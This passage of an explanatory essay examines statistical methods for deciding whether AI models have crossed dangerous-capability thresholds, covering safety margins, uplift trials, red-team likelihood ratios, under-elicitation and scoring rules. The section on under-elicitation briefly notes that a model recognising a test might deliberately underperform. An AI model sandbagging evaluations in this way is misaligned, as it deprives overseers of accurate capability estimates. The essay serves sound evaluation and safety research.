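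Anthropic made no such calculation in public, and it considered other tests as well. In its announcement, it said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively crossed the threshold. Models' knowledge of these weapons had kept improving, and the company could no longer clearly rule out the risk, which it had done for every earlier model. Under version 2.2, being unable to clearly rule out the risk was enough to require the safeguards.

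If this was a false alarm, it also did fairly little harm. Anthropic aimed the new restrictions narrowly at weapons-related requests and expected them to affect few legitimate users. The decision would have been much harder if the policy had required Anthropic to withhold the model.

### Frequent false alarms

A low cutoff produces many false alarms by design. When p* is 0.05, 19 out of 20 models whose estimates are right at the cutoff have not reached the threshold. Suppose a company assesses ten models with true speed-ups of 1.0, 1.1, and so on up to 1.9. None of them needs safeguards. With the margin, the company would act on 4.5 of them on average, compared with one if it waited for an estimate of 2.

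This isn't an objection to the margin if the errors are weighted correctly, because the company has already decided that 19 false alarms are no worse than one missed crossing. But it becomes one if each false alarm does more harm than the last. Gekker and colleagues warn about lost trust, which suggests that this might happen, since people may tolerate one needless restriction more easily than the fifth. The formula leaves this out because it gives every false alarm the same weight.

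Measuring more precisely helps more than raising the cutoff alone. If the company halves its standard deviation to 0.15, its cutoff rises to 1.75 and it acts on only two of the ten models. Its chance of missing a model exactly at the threshold stays at 5%.

Partial measures help as well. In the earlier example, monitoring was worthwhile above a probability of 2.1% and full safeguards above 7.8%. With a threshold of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the company would start monitoring at an estimate of 1.39 and add the full safeguards at 1.57. Google's tracked levels work roughly like this, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add less demanding requirements at thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

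### When every model triggers the safeguards

If assessors are very uncertain, the margin can cover the entire scale. In the running example, a standard deviation above 1.22 puts the cutoff below zero, so every model triggers the safeguards regardless of its score. The same happens with the "cannot rule out" standard when models pass all the available tests.

Anthropic came close to this with its former threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

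That was a reasonable response, because the effort of writing a report is small compared with the harm it might prevent. When a safeguard takes few resources, a company loses little by applying it to everything and can spend its testing budget on the next threshold up. Version 2.2 required something like this. Whenever Anthropic upgraded a model to ASL-3, it also had to test whether the model needed the next standard.

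Indiscriminate caution does much more harm when the action is to hold back a model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. A pause on a whole class of models may be right, but the case for it rests on the state of the safeguards rather than on where any one model falls relative to a threshold. A margin around a capability score is little help in deciding how long such a pause should last.

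### Pressure to move the line

A margin requires a company to apply safety measures to models that, by its own best estimate, are below the threshold. Each time this happens, someone at the company can reasonably ask whether the line is in the right place.

Under Google's framework, the response plan for a model that reaches an alert threshold may include updating that threshold, provided that Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the alert turns out to have been based on too easy a test, but outsiders have little ability to tell whether Google had good reason for the change. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the framework as improved overall but still reliant on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

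Anthropic has revised its thresholds repeatedly. In 2024, it downgraded the one for models that can copy themselves and adapt, making it a "checkpoint" for further testing, because it had decided that the capabilities originally specified didn't require ASL-3. In 2026, it reworded the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Under the July wording, a constant or slowing rate of progress doesn't cross the automated research threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its wording became central to the dispute over whether the company had reached a factor of two.

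A company can also keep the threshold and weaken the requirements that apply once a model crosses it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. Its only substantive change excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger in that category came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees able to steal a model. The requirements changed much more in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now treats its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't unconditionally promise to follow them alone.

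Some of these revisions were probably improvements, because a threshold written years before the models it applies to will often be wrong. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a revision corrects a bad threshold or avoids an inconvenient one. Settling thresholds at the design stage, as Gekker and colleagues advise, reduces this problem but can't remove it when the design was mistaken.

If a company publishes the formula's three parts, T, σ and p*, before the test, any later change to them is easier to see. Suppose the threshold T is 2, the standard deviation σ is 0.3, the cutoff p* is 5%, and a new model scores 1.6. To avoid acting, the company would have to raise the threshold above 2.09, claim a standard deviation below 0.24, or accept a 9% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders could check the claimed standard deviation against the company's past errors. The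 threshold and the cutoff are judgements about harm, which the company would have to defend openly.

Most thresholds are currently too vague for this. Stelling and colleagues found that only one threshold in Anthropic's older policy had a quantitative definition, the one for a dramatic acceleration in AI research, and even there the company did not say how it would measure the acceleration. For the biological threshold that Claude Opus 4 approached, Anthropic itself translated the phrase "significantly help" into benchmarks of 2.8 and 5. A margin can allow for error in measuring an uplift of 2.53, but not for the possibility that the benchmark should have been 2 or 10.

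## The case for fixing error rates in advance

A company that relies on a safety margin runs its evaluation first and then allows for whatever uncertainty is left. Before a clinical trial begins, by contrast, its designers choose the smallest effect that would matter, cap the chance of missing an effect of that size, and plan to recruit enough patients to meet the cap. AI developers could plan evaluations in the same way, starting from the lowest level of capability that would be dangerous.

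Unlike a scoring rule, which needs many graded forecasts, fixing error rates in advance works for a single study. Outsiders can also check a planned error rate before anyone has seen a result, as they can with a published margin.

### Power and the choice of null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that researchers keep unless the data strongly contradict it. The significance level, α, is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The chance of missing a real effect of a given size is β, and the study's power is 1 − β. Medical researchers conventionally set α at 5% and β at 10–20%, as Manski and Tetenov (2015) note in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*.

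In an uplift trial, some participants have an AI model and a control group doesn't. The usual null hypothesis is that the model gives no help. The stricter cap, α, then applies to false alarms, and missed crossings get the looser one. If researchers start instead from the hypothesis that the model gives dangerous help, the caps change places:

| | Null: the model gives no help | Null: the model gives dangerous help |
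|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the null shows | Some help | Less than dangerous help |
| α limits | False alarms | Missed crossings |
| A study that is too small usually leads to | Release | Safeguards |

Anthropic's former rule, which put the burden of proof on the company, amounts to the second null.

Under the first null hypothesis, a weak study looks reassuring. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) make this point about scientists who treat two non-significant results as a successful replication. A small enough sample will almost always produce that kind of success.

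A laboratory trial from 2025 shows that this can happen even to careful researchers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models. The researchers expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had 90% power to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the AI group succeeded.

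The difference was not significant, but with so few successes the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling. Even if the models had doubled the odds, the trial would most likely have found no significant difference.

### Testing for a small effect

To show that an effect is small, researchers can use an equivalence test. The standard version consists of two one-sided tests:

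1. Before the study, choose a margin m, the largest difference that would be harmless.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true difference is −m or lower.
3. Test the null hypothesis that it is m or higher.
4. Conclude that the difference is within the margin only if both tests reject their null at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. For a dangerous capability, only the third step matters, because a model that makes attackers less competent does not require safeguards.

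In Hong and colleagues' trial, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a dangerous uplift for those models and users if the smallest dangerous uplift is 5 times, but not if it is 2 times. Bacchetti (2010) objects in *Current sample size conventions* that a focus on power neglects a completed study's estimates and intervals, and here the interval is more useful than the verdict of "not significant".

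Equivalence tests can take a lot of data. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates the requirement for a developer that compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and wants to show that its accuracy hasn't changed. (The same question arises when a developer wants to apply an old safety assessment to a slightly altered model.) If the two versions disagree about whether they get a question right on a share d of the questions, the number of questions needed is

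n = (z(1 − α) + z(1 − β))² × d / m².

In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by only 0.58 percentage points in accuracy on 1,000 questions, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of them. Showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions, and halving that margin would quadruple the number. This calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. If the true difference is δ, m − |δ| replaces the margin m in the formula, so the number of questions needed grows without limit as |δ| approaches m, which makes a model just below a capability threshold the hardest kind to clear.

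Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. By contrast, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) set a margin of 2 points, on the grounds that no smaller difference could plausibly affect a deployment decision. It found equivalence in 4 of 12 comparisons between ways of running a model on safety tests. One scaffold's overall effect was statistically significant but within the margin, meaning it was real but too small to matter.

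### How many people an uplift trial needs

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want uplift studies to put avoiding misses ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of usual practice in behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model does more harm. They define uplift, U, as performance with AI divided by performance without it. They recommend that researchers choose the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, for example U = 5, and design the study to have at least 95% power to detect it with α at 5%. If the result is not significant, researchers should run an equivalence test before suggesting that the model is safe.

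Suppose researchers repeat the laboratory trial under these rules. Let u be the success rate without AI and a the rate with it. If the researchers test only for an increase, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z(1 − α) + z(1 − β))² × [u(1 − u) + a(1 − a)] / (a − u)².

If u is 6.6%, a fivefold uplift gives a = 33%. Both z values are 1.645, so the first factor is 10.8. The remaining factor is (0.062 + 0.221)/0.264², or 4.06. The trial therefore needs 44 people per group, or 88 in all. A standard correction for small numbers raises this to about 50 per group. Hong and colleagues' trial was big enough, but many earlier trials were smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list an Anthropic trial with eight participants per group and another with ten.

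The number of participants needed depends heavily on the smallest uplift that counts as dangerous. To detect an uplift of 2.8, the lower of Anthropic's two benchmarks in the Claude Opus 4 trial, the laboratory study would need 163 people per group. To detect an uplift of 2, it would need 438, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The number also depends on the control group's success rate: if that had been 18.8%, as Hong and colleagues expected, 119 people per group would have been enough to detect an uplift of 2.

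A fivefold uplift isn't a suitable target for every test. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, the control group scored 25%, so a perfect score from the AI group would have been only a fourfold uplift. On computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Some people would already consider that uplift, roughly 3.4-fold, dangerous.

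Researchers also disagree about what to do when a study measures many outcomes. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing α by the number of tests. But in a study planned for 95% power, dividing α by 20 raises the chance of missing the target effect on any one measure from 5% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend lenient corrections and ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results.

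Amazon took the strict approach in a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a pre-release model, and experts graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required an improvement to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and to be at least 10% of the measure's range. The improvement also had to appear both when people planned from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan. Only the improvement in radiological plans met all these conditions, and Amazon added safeguards and retested the model before wider release.

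Each added condition makes false alarms rarer and missed crossings more common. The 10% rule applies to the measured improvement, so that rule alone would miss a true improvement of exactly 10% about half the time. The study is therefore good evidence of radiological uplift, but much weaker evidence that the model was safe in the other three domains.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends an even stricter limit on false alarms, an α of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. That makes sense in a young scientific field, where researchers want to avoid building on false results. But for a company deciding whether to add safeguards, acting on a false alarm may do little damage.

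Even Vaccaro and colleagues propose capping both error rates at 5%, although their argument that one error is worse implies that the caps should differ. In the trial with 44 people per group, raising the significance level (α) to 20% would reduce the chance of missing a fivefold uplift from 5% to about 0.7% without any more participants. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) argues that researchers can choose the significance level based on the relative harm of the two errors, so the theory of testing doesn't require the conventional 5%.

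### What a clean test run proves

Many safety tests have no human participants. An evaluator sends a model a set of prompts and counts the harmful outputs, and a developer may then report that there were none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model produces harmful outputs at a dangerous rate h, or it does so at a lower, acceptable rate rh, where r is between 0 and 1. If the n trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − h)ⁿ for the dangerous model and (1 − rh)ⁿ for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

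Λ = [(1 − h)/(1 − rh)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the clean run is no evidence either way, and smaller ratios favour the acceptable rate. Suppose the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, gives a ratio of 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

To bring the ratio down to some target τ, an evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − h)/(1 − rh)] ≈ −ln τ / (h(1 − r)).

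The target follows from the costs of the two errors. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of a missed crossing divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is dangerous. After a clean run the odds are O × Λ. The company should release the model only if these odds are at most 1/L, which is the action cutoff p* expressed as odds. Setting O × Λ equal to 1/L gives

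τ = 1/(L × O).

With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01. The table shows how many clean trials this requires when the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one. The last column gives the number required by a simple error-rate cap, which keeps a dangerous model's chance of a clean run below 5%.

| Dangerous rate | Trials needed for τ = 0.01 | Trials needed for the 5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 299 |
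| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

A model with a clean run can have more than a 5% chance of being dangerous even when the test meets the 5% cap. If a dangerous model fails 1 trial in 100, it has a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials, but an acceptable model has only a 22% chance. If the two kinds of model were equally likely beforehand, a clean run leaves an 18% probability that the model is dangerous. With a loss ratio of 100, the company should act at any probability above about 1%.

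The larger numbers depend on assumptions that a developer could adjust in its own favor. If it assumed before testing that the odds of danger were only 1 to 10, it would need 458 trials instead of 915. If it assumed that the acceptable rate was a tenth of the dangerous one, it would need 509. A developer that cites a clean run should therefore state its prior odds and its acceptable rate, as well as the number of prompts.

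For rare harms, no realistic number of prompts is enough. A dangerous rate of 1 in 100,000 would require more than 900,000 independent trials. Kaur treats 100,000 as a practical limit, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. A modest test can be informative when the harm is common. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a single harmful output in 520 prompts is evidence for the acceptable rate, since a dangerous model would produce about five.

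All of this concerns how often a model does something harmful, but many capability thresholds depend on whether it can do so at all. Thousands of failures leave that question open, and one reproducible success can settle it.

### Better tests instead of more prompts

Kaur's formula also covers red teams that adapt their attacks as they go. In that case, h is the chance that the whole procedure draws out the harm from a dangerous model, and rh is the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If these chances are 90% and 10% (Kaur's illustrative figures), a failure by the red team gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Three independent failures bring it to 1/729, well below the target of 0.01. With fixed prompts and a dangerous rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 clean trials to match one of those failures.

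The red team's failure is informative only if the team is more likely to succeed against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one, and the size of that gap matters. If the team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, each failure gives a ratio of only 2/3, and it would take 12 failures to reach the target. Knowing an attack's success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough. Even estimating that rate requires trying the procedure on a model that definitely has the capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result of such a check.

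These calculations require independent trials. A red team that sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last, has completed only one trial. Fixed test sets have a milder version of this problem because they often contain many variants of the same prompt. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the test provides only as much information as a set of independent prompts about 29% of its size. The required number of trials would then rise from 915 to roughly 3,100. The prompts also have to resemble what the model will face in use, since a clean run on one kind of prompt doesn't limit how high the harm rate could be on another.

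### The size of each mistake

An error-rate cap limits how often a study misses a dangerous model, but it doesn't account for how much harm each miss would do. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) makes this objection to hypothesis tests in medicine. A 5% chance of choosing the wrong treatment should be less acceptable when the wrong treatment is much worse, but the conventional test uses the same 5% either way.

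A power calculation based on an effect size partly answers the objection, because larger effects are harder to miss. Suppose safeguards are worthwhile above an uplift of 2, and the harm from missing a model grows in proportion to how far its uplift exceeds 2. The table shows what would happen in the trial with 44 people per group if the company added safeguards only after a significant result.

| True uplift | Chance of missing it | Harm if missed | Expected harm |
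|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 57% | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 3.5 | 28% | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 17% | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 5% | 3.0 | 0.15 |

The trial meets its cap at an uplift of 5, but its expected harm is nearly three times as high at 3.5. A company that looked only at the cap would not notice this. Given enough graded cases, a score based on the consequences of the wrong action would show it, because it weights each missed crossing by the resulting harm.

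Manski and Tetenov propose accounting for the size of the harm when planning a study. They define regret as the expected loss from sometimes choosing the wrong action, and recommend a sample large enough to keep regret below a chosen limit whatever the truth is. In the example, about 100 people per group would keep the expected harm from missed crossings below 0.15 at every level of uplift. This keeps the main attraction of fixed error rates, which is that a company must meet a standard before it sees the data. However, the company also has to estimate the harm from each mistake, which a simple cap on error rates does not require.

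Some researchers doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends "description over power". It argues that a detailed account of how people use a model is more useful than a yes-or-no answer, and that regulators and designers didn't yet need a "go/no-go" verdict. The first argument is sound for studies that try to understand uplift, but the second doesn't apply to a company whose safety framework makes release depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

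## When evaluations understate what a model can do

Under-elicitation mostly pushes evaluation results down, and running more test tasks doesn't correct it. The margin formula and the caps on error rates don't account for this bias, because both treat error as noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a result.

Let θ be the level a model could reach with the best elicitation that a serious user might manage. Write g for the elicitation gap and e for noise that averages zero. The estimate is then

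x = θ − g + e.

Deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises a test would also add to g.

### Margins and weights that allow only for noise

In the earlier example of a speed-up in AI research, the threshold is 2 and the action cutoff is 5%. A company that accounts only for noise acts on estimates above 1.51 if the standard deviation is 0.3, and above 1.84 if it is 0.1. The table shows how often the company would miss a model that is exactly at the threshold.

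| Elicitation gap | Standard deviation of 0.3 | Standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 99% |

When a model can do more than its evaluation shows, more precise measurement makes the decision worse. The wide margin happened to cover part of the gap, and the company lost that protection when it ran more tasks and narrowed the margin.

The company can instead include the gap in the margin. If it expects a gap of about μ, with a standard deviation of τ, it should act when

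x > T − μ − z(1 − p*)√(σ² + τ²).

With μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.2, the cutoff is 1.01 when σ is 0.3 and 1.23 when σ is 0.1. A test with no noise would raise it only to 1.27, because the company still wouldn't know the size of the gap. So beyond a certain point, the testing budget is better spent on elicitation than on more tasks.

An example protocol from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, deals with the two errors separately. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval includes the threshold, it should rerun all the tasks, correcting for early stopping, until the interval falls below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. On its own, this rule would clear a model with a true speed-up of 2.1 and a gap of 0.3, since the interval would shrink around 1.8. But METR also tells developers to adjust the score for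 what further elicitation or training might add before they compare it with the threshold.

Changing the weights in a scoring rule doesn't help either. Suppose one assessor gave this model a 90% chance of having reached 2, and another gave it 10%. A later study uses the same poor scaffold, measures 1.8, and records the threshold as not reached. The first assessor was right but gets a worse Brier score, 0.81 compared with 0.01 for the second. If the company counts this level four times as much, the scores become 3.24 and 0.04. The proof that weighted scores reward honesty still holds, but whatever the weights, they reward an honest forecast of the later study's result.

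### How large the shortfall might be

To measure how far an evaluation understates a model's ability, evaluators can run the same tasks before and after trying to improve the model's performance. The improvement is a lower bound on the original gap, since further work might raise the score again. Under METR's protocol, they refine the prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning on one set of tasks and test on another, so that they don't mistake memorised solutions for better elicitation. They have done enough when another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the results. They should also read the transcripts of failed runs to find out whether a bug or a bad scaffold caused the failure, and budget at least twice as much for compute on each task as it would cost to have a human do it.

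These corrections can go too far. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model's capabilities if they wrongly treat some of its failures as spurious.

A modest gap in success rates can mean a large gap in capability. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, and tasks at each level take a human about four times as long as those at the level below. L is the sum of a model's success rates across the levels, and it converts to a "time horizon" of 4^L/60 hours. One of METR's example profiles has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the success rate by ten percentage points at five of the levels, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours.

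METR now defines a model's time horizon as how long humans take to complete tasks that the model succeeds at half the time, and its chart of these horizons is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart leaves out much of what models can do, because METR doesn't test them in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models. According to the post, these "harnesses" improved real-world capability more than better models did between April and December 2025. The post relies on what software engineers noticed at the time, which is weaker evidence than running the same tasks with and without the harness. But if the post is right, the gap between measured and actual capability grew during 2025, and a company that had measured it in the spring would have used too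 small a margin by the winter.

Other evidence suggests that METR's chart overstates what models can do in ordinary work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Models succeeded 80% of the time only on real tasks up to about nine minutes long at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from the chart were 33 and 41 times longer. OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

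Tidy test tasks can push an estimate up while weak elicitation pushes it down, so the overall error can go either way. Which effect matters more probably depends on the threat. An attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, so tidy tasks are a fair proxy for much of cybersecurity, and weak elicitation is the greater worry. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is promising, so a high score on tidy tasks may be weak evidence that a model can replace a researcher.

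### Scoring without knowing the truth

All the scoring rules need an outcome, but nobody observes θ, so the closest substitute is the best result anyone has obtained so far. One success can show that a model has a capability, but failures can't show that it lacks one. A record that a model crossed a threshold is therefore fairly reliable, while later results may overturn a record that it didn't.

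If assessors are scored against later studies that miss some crossings, they have a reason to report probabilities that are too low. Suppose an assessor believes that a model has an 8% chance of having reached T, and that later studies detect only half of real crossings. The chance that a study will record a crossing is then 4%, and under any strictly proper score the assessor does best to report 4%. A company with an action cutoff of 5% would wait, although it would have acted if the assessor had reported the 8%. The company could correct the forecast by dividing it by the detection rate, but to estimate that rate it would need to know about the crossings that the studies missed.

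Many models are also never evaluated a second time. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its capacity is limited and that it may skip some releases.

### Grading against later elicitation

A partial remedy is to ask for a forecast of how well the model will do after a fixed period of further elicitation, which people can observe. The scheme below is an illustration rather than any developer's known practice.

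1. Before the first assessment, the company fixes T, the weights, the length of the period (say, six months) and the budget for further elicitation.
2. The assessor tests the model and states the probability that the later result will exceed each of several levels.
3. A separate team spends the six months trying to get more out of the model.
4. The team picks its best method and measures the model once with it, on new tasks. The company grades the assessor's forecast against this result, with extra weight near T.

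The new tasks matter because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If the team compared 20 equally good methods, each with an independent error of about 4 points, the highest score would be about 7.5 points too high on average.

Suppose T is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model scores 52 at first. Assessor A expects further elicitation to add nothing, and forecasts 52 with a standard deviation of 4. Assessor B expects it to add 6 points, and forecasts 58 with a standard deviation of 6.

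| Level | Weight | A's chance of exceeding it | B's chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

If the company repeats the original test and gets 53, A's weighted score is 0.10 and B's is 0.56, so A wins. If it waits for the elicitation team, which gets 61, A scores 3.94 and B scores 1.60, so B wins. The forecasts and weights are the same in both cases, and the winner changes only because of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability.

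The score also depends on who does the elicitation. A scoring rule can reward honesty only if the assessor can't influence the outcome. An assessor who forecasts a low result and then runs the elicitation team can make the forecast come true by not trying very hard. A developer is similarly tempted if it would rather not find that its model has crossed a threshold, so it would be better for an outside team with a guaranteed budget to do the elicitation.

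However good the team is, its result is only a lower bound on θ, because someone may find a better scaffold in the seventh month or an attacker may have ten times the budget. The company would learn how much its assessors underestimate what a known amount of extra effort can achieve, but it would still have to guess what more effort would add. It must also choose safeguards before the six months end, so the grade comes too late to help with that model.

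Few models come near T, which also makes it hard to tell whether A or B is right. A large disagreement may need only a few models to settle. If B is right that each such model has a 37% chance of ending up above 60, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five will, compared with about 10% if A is right. But distinguishing a 5% risk from an 8% risk would take nearly 400 models at conventional error rates. Even the five-model calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when the same team uses the same scaffold on all of them. Forecasts for weaker models would supply more cases, but those models' gaps may be of a different size.

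### Choosing what to test next

Weighted scores can also guide the testing itself. An honest assessor's expected threshold-weighted CRPS is the term left over in the proof that the score is proper:

∫ w(z) G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz,

where G(z) is again the probability that the level is at or below z. Gathering evidence can reduce this term. It is large when the assessor is unsure which side of an important level the truth is on.

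Friedli, Gautier and colleagues (2025), in *CRPS-Based Targeted Sequential Design with Application in Chemical Space*, used it to choose chemistry experiments. They wanted to find molecules that switch shape at long wavelengths of light, in a dataset of 392, and set the threshold at the 80th percentile. Their procedure works like this:

1. Fit a statistical model to the molecules measured so far. For every other molecule, it gives a predicted wavelength and a standard deviation.
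2. Calculate the expected weighted score for each unmeasured molecule.
3. Measure the molecule with the highest expected score, since it has the most uncertainty where it matters.
4. Update the statistical model and repeat.

A more thorough version of step 3 is to estimate how measuring each candidate would change the predictions for all the others, and choose the one that should leave the least weighted uncertainty overall.

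They tried both versions on simulated measurements, starting from 30 molecules and adding 50, and repeated this 60 times. The simple version with a step weight reduced the median weighted score by about 25% compared with choosing molecules at random. The thorough version with a bell-shaped weight around the threshold reduced it by about 15%, roughly the same as an established method. The reductions were similar on the real measurements.

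The two weights also led to different mistakes, which matters more for AI safety. The step weight mostly selected molecules above the threshold, so its positive classifications were more accurate, but it missed more of the molecules that really were above the threshold. The bell-shaped weight selected molecules near the threshold and missed fewer. A developer that worries mainly about missing threshold crossings should therefore prefer the bell-shaped weight.

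A developer could treat each combination of a capability and an elicitation method as a candidate for the next test. Suppose the threshold T is 60 and all the weight is at T. A candidate with an estimate of 57 ± 5 has an expected score of 0.20, one with 45 ± 15 has 0.13, and one with 75 ± 4 has almost zero. The developer would test the first one next. The second ranks above the third because its estimate is much more uncertain, although both estimates are 15 points from the threshold. But a candidate at 45 ± 3 also has an expected score near zero, even if its true level is 65 and a bad scaffold lowered the estimate. To avoid missing such cases, the standard deviations have to include uncertainty about elicitation as well as noise.

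Evaluators can choose individual tasks in a similar way, using item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and professional exams. In its common form, the chance that a model at level θ solves a task of difficulty b is

P(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The information the task provides about models near T is a²P(T)(1 − P(T)). This is greatest when a model at the threshold would solve the task half the time. A task that such a model would solve 99% of the time provides about one twenty-fifth as much, so 100 well-chosen tasks are worth about 2,500 easy ones.

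This requires knowing how hard each task is for AI, and human completion time is an imperfect guide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better on a set of proper scoring rules. An evaluator who relied on human time would overestimate how much more ability a 30-minute task requires of AI than a 2-minute one.

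### Near the current frontier or far beyond it

Putting every test near T also has a drawback, which Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) explored with a mathematical model in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They assume that tests never overstate how dangerous a system is, so the highest level any test detects is a lower bound on the true level. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per level, the probability that every test between a and y misses a system at level y is exp(−k(y − a)). The lower bound then falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average.

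Their scale runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compared strong tests (k = 2) with weaker ones (k = 0.5), first over the whole scale and then with the rate dropping to 0.1 above level 6. The lag is how many levels the system climbs past the threshold before a test detects the crossing, if one ever does.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
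| Strong throughout | Almost none | 0.5 |
| Weaker throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weaker up to level 6 | About 40% | 1.27 |

Most early detection comes from tests just above the threshold, but tests further up provide more chances to catch a system that those tests missed. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold well above level 6, where testing was sparse, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80% for both kinds of test. When they put nearly all the testing above level 6 and left the threshold at level 5, they had almost no warning before the system crossed it.

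Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should be split between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. Testing only near the frontier lets the estimates fall further behind over time, while testing only at a distant threshold hides the trend towards it and may leave a government or company unprepared. This fits the case for a mixed score. But the numbers are illustrative, and they admit that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that k is difficult to infer from real evaluations.

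### When the tests become too easy

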